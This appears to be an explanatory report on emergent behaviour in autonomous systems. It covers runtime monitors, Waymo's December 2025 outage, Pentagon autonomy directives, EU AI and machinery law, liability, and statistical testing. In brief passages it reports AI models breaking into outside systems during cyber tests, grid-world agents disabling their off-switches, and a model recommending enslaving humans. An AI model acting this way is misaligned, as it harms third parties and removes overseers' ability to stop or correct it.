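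The assumption about the sensor is often the hardest to justify. If the monitor relies on a neural network to recognise people, its guarantee is only as reliable as the network. A laser scanner is simpler, but it may miss a glass door. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, including some on avoiding collisions and applying the right force, and monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. But tests on a physical arm revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation, so assumptions like the braking rate need checking on the real machine.

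If the monitor's condition is so cautious that it always allows for a wet floor and an approaching person, the robot will brake for many harmless pallets. The designers also need a rule for returning control to the planner. If the planner resumed as soon as the distance exceeded 1.6 metres, the robot might repeatedly start and stop, so the designers might make the planner wait until there are 2.5 metres of free floor.

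The monitor enforces only the limit its designers gave it. A monitor that prevents collisions would not free the two hospital robots, because they are in no danger of colliding.

### When stopping is not safe

A warehouse robot can usually stop safely where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The duty to deactivate a misbehaving weapon also makes sense only if the weapon is safer once deactivated. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) therefore distinguishes fail-safe systems from *fail-degraded* and *fail-operational* ones. Broadly, a fail-degraded system continues with reduced abilities, like a car that drives slowly to the next lay-by after losing a sensor. A fail-operational system continues to do its full job, usually because it has a backup for the failed part.

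Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it cannot use GPS. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. On the way it might fly too close to a wall, hit equipment or, in the worst case, cause a fire or explosion. The drone's backup controller has to navigate as well as land, so it is much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

The switching condition must also allow for the time the drone needs to return. If the flight back takes eight minutes, the monitor must turn the drone round while the battery has more than eight minutes of power left. If the monitor acted only on a low-battery warning at five minutes, the drone would not have enough power to get back.

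Stopping can be dangerous for a car, too, depending on where it is and how many other cars have stopped. Perrow's warning that safeguards can cause accidents applies especially to fleets whose vehicles share a safeguard, because one event can trigger it in hundreds of them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of the dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

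Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power outage, explains how its cars responded. They treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go, but may also ask a remote human assistant to confirm their choice. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited where they were and added to the congestion.

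A small excess of requests can cause a long delay. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. They can cope with 35 requests a minute. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes, perhaps in the middle of an intersection. (These numbers are invented. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote assistants in March 2026 for about 3,000 cars across the country.)

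Waymo's December account gave the number of signals its cars crossed but not the number of cars that got stuck. In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the outage. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had refused to disclose this figure at a hearing in January, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company.

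A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once to reach the total of 1,593 stops. Some reports wrongly treat each stop as a different car. Waymo says its cars request this check "occasionally", but the counts suggest a high rate of roughly one long stop for every four or five signals crossed. The counts of stops and crossings may not cover exactly the same hours.

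More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but a delay of a few minutes can matter a great deal when an ambulance is behind the car. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that emergency workers moved.

The city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), says at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor finally contacted the company's executives directly.

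Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. and began sending cars to park or return to their depots. A manager told city supervisors that the company had not stopped sooner because its protocol was to take passengers to their destinations. The protocol was reasonable for each passenger, but it kept more cars on streets where they could get stuck.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether a car that waits in an active traffic lane has reached a safe state. Under SAE J3016's definitions, a highly automated car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without a human. Smith has argued for years that this term needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in traffic in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, in which a person has to be ready to help.

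Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other. An assistant who answers requests in order may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting. Someone has to free the front car first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. Smith speculates that poor methods for sorting and reassigning requests made the delays worse.

The outage resembles the hospital deadlock, and the shortage of assistants made it worse. Waiting for advice is a sensible precaution for one uncertain car, but it depends on other cars not needing advice at the same time, and a power cut makes them all uncertain at once. A test with one car and one dark signal would probably have missed the problem, because an assistant would have answered promptly.

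### What Waymo and the authorities changed

Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". If the cars send fewer requests to the assistants, the queue should be shorter. But the checks were meant to catch mistakes, so cars that ask less often may make more of them. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants used to correct the cars, which Waymo did not report in its account.

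At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo said it had also changed its response to power cuts, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It apologised for the delays but did not say how many extra staff it had hired. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices fed into Waymo's software, but its representative would not commit to this at the hearing. Such notices would limit the effect of stalled cars even when nobody knew why they had stalled.

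A California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, gave companies until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. Such a line would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but somebody still has to be able to move the car. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis reprinted by Insurance Journal, Koopman said regulators should also demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut off mobile networks as well as traffic lights, leaving the cars unable to contact their remote assistants.

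On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded again, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries, but said that some cars ran out of power and needed towing. A limit on how many cars may enter a crowded district might have prevented this where better handling of dark signals would not, since the limit would apply whatever the reason for the crowd.

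The mayor then asked California for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

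## What weapons policy and AI law require

Few binding rules mention emergent behaviour by name. An exception is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal order on autonomy in weapons, which makes analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" part of testing. Civilian law more often limits a manufacturer's duties to risks it could reasonably have foreseen.

### Which weapons the directive covers

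The U.S. Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of one model. A drone that searches for and attacks any tank of a certain model in a valley is therefore autonomous, even if an officer chose the model and the valley.

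Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. Their involvement may end before launch.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
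|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model in an area | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes | No |
| Naval mine | No | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| Program that attacks enemy computers by itself | No | No |

The missile and the ship's gun do not need senior review, an extra approval by top officials, but they must still pass the directive's tests. The directive does not cover the last three systems, though other rules may.

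The most striking gap is that the directive does not cover hacking programs. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations that nobody had meant to attack. If a military program did the same, the result would closely resemble an unintended engagement.

### Limits that hold whatever goes wrong

The directive is meant to make unintended engagements acceptably rare. These are uses of force that hit people or objects nobody intended to target, and they include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

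One requirement works even when nobody has predicted what will cause a failure. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy radar stations inside a square of 10 by 10 kilometres within 40 minutes. If enemy decoys unexpectedly interacted with the drone's route planner and sent it round in circles, the time limit would still end the mission. But neither limit would prevent the drone from attacking an ambulance inside the square that it mistook for a radar truck in the fifth minute.

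The directive also applies the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of them, *Governable*, requires AI to be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and requires a way to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Deactivation is easier to design and test than the detection of unintended consequences. Testers can press the switch and see whether the weapon stops. To detect an unintended consequence, a system needs some representation of what people intended, so developers again face the problem of writing a complete specification.

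The switch has a weakness too, because it needs a working link to the weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that people expect autonomous weapons to be useful where communications are poor or jammed. An operator may therefore be least able to stop a weapon in the conditions the military bought it for. The automatic limits on time and area matter more there because they work without that link.

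### Testing for what nobody anticipated

Section 3 of the directive requires weapons to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not define emergent behaviour or prescribe a method for finding it.

The phrase is better read as meaning that testers should put the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and investigate whatever surprises them. Taken literally, it would require people to analyse something they have not thought of. Testing reveals only the surprises that the tests happen to provoke, so the value of the requirement depends on how varied the tests are.

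Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Engineers describe a weapon's status by its *operating state*, and a *state transition matrix* describes how it can move between states. A drone with four states (patrol, track, attack and return) would have 12 possible changes from one state to another. Adding a fifth state, in which the drone waits for an operator's answer, would raise the number to 20. One of the eight new changes leads directly from waiting to attack, and a coding mistake could let the drone make that change without an answer.

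The directive therefore provides for testers to examine behaviour in each new or revised state. Changes to the matrix may also require a new operational test of the whole weapon. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, decides when these steps are necessary.

This approach suits hand-written software better than learned components. If engineers retrain the drone's image classifier on new pictures, the drone keeps the same five states and the same matrix. It still moves from track to attack, but it may track different objects. A broader rule has to cover this case by requiring appropriate testing of any change, to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features.

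The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data. Before fielding, officials must verify that they can do this fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". The provision is realistic, since it assumes that some unintended behaviour will get through.

Careful retesting delays the correction of faults. Suppose drones start attacking empty lorries because of a new kind of decoy. Engineers can retrain the classifier overnight, but thoroughly testing the new version takes three weeks. In the meantime, the commander has to stop using the drones, keep using them with the known fault, or use the new version, which may have an unknown fault. The directive requires automated testing tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, which shortens the wait, but it sets no rule for choosing among these options.

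### Senior review and waivers

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

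At the first review, the officials check that the design minimises failures and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the plans for testing are adequate. By the second, there must be evidence from tests and a system in place to monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. People can disagree about what counts as substantial. A hundred small updates might each be too minor to trigger a review, even if together they make the weapon behave quite differently from the version the officials approved.

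The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover Section 3, so the weapon must still be tested, including the analysis of emergent behaviour. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now notify Congress of any waiver.

### An overdue update

These requirements come from the January 2023 version of the directive. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the 2012 policy had not changed. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 version as the latest.

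A larger change to the directive may be under way or already complete. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should do, and pointed out that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. By law it must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons.

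The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a robust system as one that keeps up its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Car makers can restrict a driverless van to conditions it handles well, provided that it copes safely with leaving them. The memorandum's stricter definition makes sense for weapons, because an enemy has every reason to force them out of such conditions, but it is much harder to show that a system meets it.

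In the letter questioning the update, Gallego asked what would make up for any shortened tests. The concern is reasonable because the Pentagon was already short of independent oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing routes. Not all of these projects are autonomous weapons, but a rule that relies on DOT&E to order retests is weaker for projects DOT&E does not oversee.

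A later GAO report also found gaps in compliance. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

Suppliers can also impose limits, though the Pentagon has resisted this. In January 2026 the defence secretary ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. If suppliers cannot restrict how the military uses their models, limits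 on that use depend more on the military's own rules.

### A manual that leaves out the newest AI

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, gives testers more detailed instructions. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers many kinds of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including non-weapons. Tests of a complete system must include "characterization of emergent behavior" as the system learns and changes, and the test team must document unexpected or emergent behaviour.

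The directive does not define the term, but the manual defines emergent behaviours as unexpected behaviours that arise from interactions of simple components within a complex AI system and are not explicitly programmed. This definition combines all three common meanings of "emergent": interaction, surprise and absence from the specification.

That definition is narrow because a behaviour has to meet every part of it. Suppose two armed drones block each other's flight path, much as the hospital robots block the corridor. If an engineer had predicted this, it would not be unexpected and so would not count as emergent. One could also argue that two drones are not simple components within one AI system. A team that wanted to report few emergent behaviours could use both arguments. The directive's wording is better in this respect, because "unanticipated emergent behavior" implies that some emergent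 behaviour is anticipated.

Some of the manual's other provisions do not depend on the definition. Testers must measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, and whether its users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if a system causes problems in service.

The manual's biggest gap is that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes language models. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. The department intends to add the other kinds once their test procedures mature.

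Admitting that a procedure is not ready is more honest than prescribing one that does not work. But the excluded kinds of AI have produced some of the clearest examples of unexpected behaviour. Trial-and-error learning led agents in small grid worlds to disable their own off-switches, and further training on insecure code led a language model to recommend enslaving humans. The June memorandum calls for the most advanced AI models, which are generative, to be available to national security staff "without delay".

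The directive would still apply to a weapon that used reinforcement learning, so testers would have to analyse its emergent behaviour without the manual's procedures. Other guidance, such as the department's guidebook for developmental testing, may help, but it is not binding.

The manual still seems to be in force. It is based on an instruction issued the same day. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists that instruction and shows no replacement for it in entries up to April 2026. New procedures may follow soon, because the June memorandum ordered officials to submit standard test methods for AI within 120 days, by 3 October.

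### The strike on Minab

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows why the definition of an autonomous weapon matters. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children.

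The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials point to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how far the data, the software or the people were responsible.

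It is doubtful that Directive 3000.09 applies to Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank them. Maven does similar work, so someone could argue that Maven and the missiles launched on its recommendations form one weapon system.

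The exclusion seems the more natural reading, since a targeting program can serve many weapons without being part of any of them. The choice makes little difference to the level of approval, because even a combined system would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, if a person selected each target. But the tests in Section 3 would apply to a combined system and not to Maven as a separate program.

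The definition of an unintended engagement also fits the case poorly. Suppose officers meant to hit a building because an outdated database record listed it as a military site, and the missile hit it. The strike could still count as an unintended engagement because the children were not the intended targets, but a weapon that worked perfectly would have carried it out. Testing the weapon would not have revealed that the record was outdated.

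Human approval is a weaker safeguard at high speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Individual decisions may have taken longer, since many teams may have worked at once and some may have prepared targets well in advance, but the checks still had to keep up with the overall rate. The directive classifies a system as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, however little time the operator spends on each.

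Manual 5000.101 is a better fit in principle, because it covers AI systems that are not weapons and requires testers to evaluate how people and machines work together. But it would exclude any part of Maven that relied on a language model.

### What the EU AI Act requires designers to foresee

Civilian law covers many more products and usually limits its duties to *foreseeable* risks. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest example, though it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes. Its strictest duties for civilian products apply to *high-risk* systems. A hospital robot's AI would be high-risk if, for example, it kept the robot from hitting people and European product law required an outside body to assess the robot. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own approval rules.

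The maker of a high-risk system must manage risk throughout the system's life. The maker must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, address the risks it finds, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act's definition of misuse is unusually helpful for addressing emergent behaviour because it covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A manufacturer that sells delivery robots to hospitals can easily foresee that two of them will meet in a corridor, so it could hardly defend itself by pointing out that each robot works well alone.

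Makers of systems that keep learning after sale must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a delivery robot learns which corridors are quick. One busy afternoon it gets stuck outside the children's ward, so it starts to avoid that corridor. It then collects no new data there, so it never learns that the corridor is usually empty and keeps delivering to the ward last. Its maker could prevent this by having the robot occasionally try the corridor again.

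Some learning would also change the product that the outside body assessed. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A maker might specify that the robot may learn new routes but never a higher speed. This rule gives designers a reason to decide beforehand what the robot may learn.

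Because nobody can foresee every problem, the Act also requires makers to monitor their systems after sale. A maker must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the results in its risk management. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The maker must also report a serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner if somebody has died.

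The reporting threshold is high. If two robots block a corridor for ten minutes and no one is harmed, the manufacturer does not have to report it. The manufacturer's monitoring should still detect this, but another manufacturer whose robots have the same stop rule might never hear of it.

Under the EU AI Act's original 2024 timetable, most duties for high-risk AI systems apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

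### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, applies more directly to robot design. It specifically addresses machines with *self-evolving behaviour*, meaning that their behaviour or logic changes through learning.

The manufacturer's duty to assess risk is limited to hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, as an intended evolution of its behaviour. The word "intended" narrows the duty further. A robot meant to learn faster routes may foreseeably learn to cut corners closely, but it is less clear whether the assessment must cover behaviour that the learning was never meant to produce.

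The regulation makes up for this by limiting the machine. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions so that an investigator can find out what happened.

A limit on movement applies even if the manufacturer could not have foreseen why the machine would break it. If a robot's permitted space ends at the operating theatre door, the robot must stay out, whatever it has learned. The manufacturer has to foresee only that the robot should not be in the theatre, which is much easier than foreseeing every way it might end up there. Such a limit would not prevent the corridor deadlock, because both robots are doing their task in the space assigned to them.

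Learned components that perform safety functions also face a stricter procedure, in which an independent body must assess whether they comply and the manufacturer's own declaration is not enough.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. NIST is a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, and organisations may use its framework or ignore it. One of the differences it lists between AI and ordinary software is that failures are harder to predict when they come from the emergent properties of large pre-trained models. (A *pre-trained model* has learned general patterns from a great deal of data before anybody adapts it to a particular job.)

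The framework recommends that organisations regularly track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, using evidence of how a system performs in actual use. It also recommends that they have procedures for responding when a previously unknown risk appears, and that they assign people to override or switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

For a hospital, this could mean a named manager who reviews every unexplained stop and has the authority to take the robots out of service. This manager would probably have dealt with the corridor deadlock after the first night. But the framework does not require the hospital to appoint one, and its recommendations are so general that two hospitals could both follow them with very different degrees of care.

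### Whether foreseeability can reach emergent harm

The argument against relying on foreseeability is that if designers must guard only against foreseeable harm, and emergent harm is by nature unforeseeable, then nobody has a duty to prevent emergent harm. Victims may also have no right to compensation.

The law professor Ryan Calo has imagined a hybrid car that experiments with ways of saving fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery. One night its owner forgets to plug it in, so the car runs its engine in the closed garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the people in the house. The manufacturer could argue that nobody designed, wanted or expected this behaviour.

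The argument proves less than it seems to, because it depends on all emergent harm being unforeseeable. Under the interaction definition, emergent behaviour can be entirely predictable, as the deadlock is. A court may also describe the harm more broadly than the manufacturer would. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took a lamp inside, it fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords found liability because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

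The manufacturer of Calo's car may not have foreseen the reasoning about batteries, but exhaust fumes in closed garages have killed many people. Anyone who designs a car that can start its own engine should ask where the car might be when it does. Foreseeability can therefore cover a good deal of emergent harm, provided that courts consider the kind of harm rather than exactly how it came about.

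Some behaviour falls outside the legal duty because companies could not reasonably have foreseen it. Before 2025, a company that trained a language model on insecure code could hardly have foreseen that the model would give dangerous answers about unrelated subjects, since experts did not expect it either. Once researchers had published the effect, any company could foresee it. The legal duty therefore grows as researchers publish their findings, which helps later users but not the earliest victims. Tying the duty to foreseeability also gives a cynical company a reason not to look too hard for problems, although the legal test is usually what a reasonable company would have discovered.

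Monitoring products after sale can reveal a harm sooner, but how well it works depends on the size of the fleet. If an unforeseen flaw in a robot injures somebody once per million hours of operation, a manufacturer whose robots run for 10 million hours a year will see the first injury after about five weeks on average. A small firm whose robots run for 50,000 hours a year will wait about 20 years. Monitoring near misses would help both firms, if the flaw produces any. Monitoring is little use against a flaw whose first effect is a catastrophe.

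The other reply is *strict liability*, under which a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if it took all reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect if the victim shows that it is likely.

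Strict liability gives manufacturers a financial reason to look for harms that no regulator has listed. A company that expects to pay for every unforeseen harm will probably spend more on finding such harms early, and its insurer may insist on it. Victims can also receive compensation without showing what the designer knew.

But foreseeability still matters to some extent under strict liability. A manufacturer can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable foresight, since one obscure published paper might defeat the defence. The defence could still protect the maker of a model that misbehaves in a truly new way. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions, so liability can depend on the country.

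The directive also covers only some kinds of loss, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient who suffers a medical injury because two robots delayed a bed could have a claim, but the porter who spends every night separating the robots could not claim for that work.

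## What testing can and cannot show

Manufacturers usually offer test results to convince a regulator, customer or court that a machine is safe. The best result is a long record without failures. Such a record is strong evidence that the machine has no common failures, but showing that a failure is rare takes a far longer record than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot completes 1,000 trips without injuring anyone. It may be perfectly safe, but a robot that injures someone once in 2,000 trips on average would also have about a 61 per cent chance of completing 1,000 trips without an injury.

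More generally, if every trip carries the same probability p of an injury, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, testers need a record that a robot with a rate of p would achieve no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so n has to be at least about:

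n = 3/p

Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, a hospital needs about 3,000 trips without an injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that its robot injures someone less than once in 1,000 trips. The 95 per cent means that a robot with an injury rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20, not that this robot has a 95 per cent chance of being below that rate.

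One injury raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and a second raises it to 6.3/p. A team that restarts the count after each injury without changing the robot is cheating, because any robot will pass if it has enough attempts.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020) reports that they used a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they do better. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years.

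Moylan also cites RAND's much larger figure of 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent. The relative uncertainty in a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k, so a precision of 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has now driven roughly the smaller distance, 275 million miles, without a human driver. It had logged just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

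That total alone does not show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers. The rule of three applies only when there have been no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human rate also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's taxis work mainly in and around cities.

### Counting the combinations

A clean test record applies only to the conditions tested. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that repeating one test many times reveals little about other conditions. It lists dozens of factors that can affect an autonomous system, such as sun angle, snow, wildlife and enemy action, and estimates that they could easily produce "billions to trillions of combinations".

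Even a short list of conditions can produce too many combinations to test. If 20 conditions affect the hospital robot, such as the lighting, the floor and the weight of its load, and each has four settings, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At one simulated trip a second, a computer would need almost 35,000 years to try them all.

*Pairwise testing* has the more modest aim of trying every pair of settings together at least once. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings, so there are only 3,040 pairs of settings to cover. Each test fixes all 20 conditions and so covers 190 pairs of settings, which means 16 tests would be enough if no pair occurred twice. Some repetition is unavoidable with so many conditions, but a good plan needs only a few dozen tests.

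A pairwise test plan tries every combination of two settings, so it can reveal that a robot skids when the floor is wet and its load is heavy. The plan may miss the fault if the robot skids only when its battery is also low. With 20 conditions that each have four settings, there are 72,960 combinations of three settings, and 30 tests can cover at most 34,200 of them, less than half.

The plan also contains only the conditions that somebody listed. If "another robot ahead" is not among them, none of the 1.1 trillion tests would expose the deadlock in which two robots block a corridor, although a single test could if that condition were included.

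### Estimating what testers have not seen

Testers can use the surprises they have already seen to estimate how much they are still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Under the *Good-Turing estimate*, if n₁ kinds of surprise have each appeared exactly once in N runs, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about n₁/N.

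Suppose the hospital simulates 10,000 robot trips and sorts any unexpected behaviour into kinds. Some kinds occur repeatedly, such as a robot stopping for its own reflection, but twelve occur only once, each on a different trip. Dividing those twelve by the 10,000 trips gives an estimated 0.12 per cent chance that the next trip will show a new kind of unexpected behaviour.

Any of the 10,000 trips could have come last. The last trip would have shown something new only if its surprise occurred on no other trip, which is true of exactly 12 trips. The next trip should be no different, so its chance of showing something new is about 12 in 10,000.

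At a 0.12 per cent chance per trip, a hospital group with 500 robots, each making ten trips a day, should expect about six new kinds of surprise on the first day, which might be a good reason to keep testing.

The estimate assumes that the next trip comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones. An estimate from a simulator applies to the next simulated trip, and to a real corridor only if the simulator is faithful. Testers also have to notice each surprise and decide which surprises are of the same kind. If they treat "stuck behind a bed" and "stuck behind a trolley" as one kind, they may have fewer kinds that occur only once, and the estimate will fall even though the robot has not changed. The estimate also does not measure severity, so the next new surprise could be a pointless detour or a robot parked across a fire exit.

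### Parts that pass alone

Moylan argues that existing test methods suit either separate components or broad demonstrations of a whole system, which lack the depth to find and fix emergent behaviour. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense similarly warns of subsystems that appear to perform well separately but fail when combined. Modular designs make parts easier to replace, but the department cautions that they can also hide how the parts depend on one another.

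A robot that makes 3,000 trips alone has been tested 3,000 times on driving but never on meeting another robot. In the rule of three, n is therefore zero for meetings, so the trips prove nothing about how the robot will handle them.

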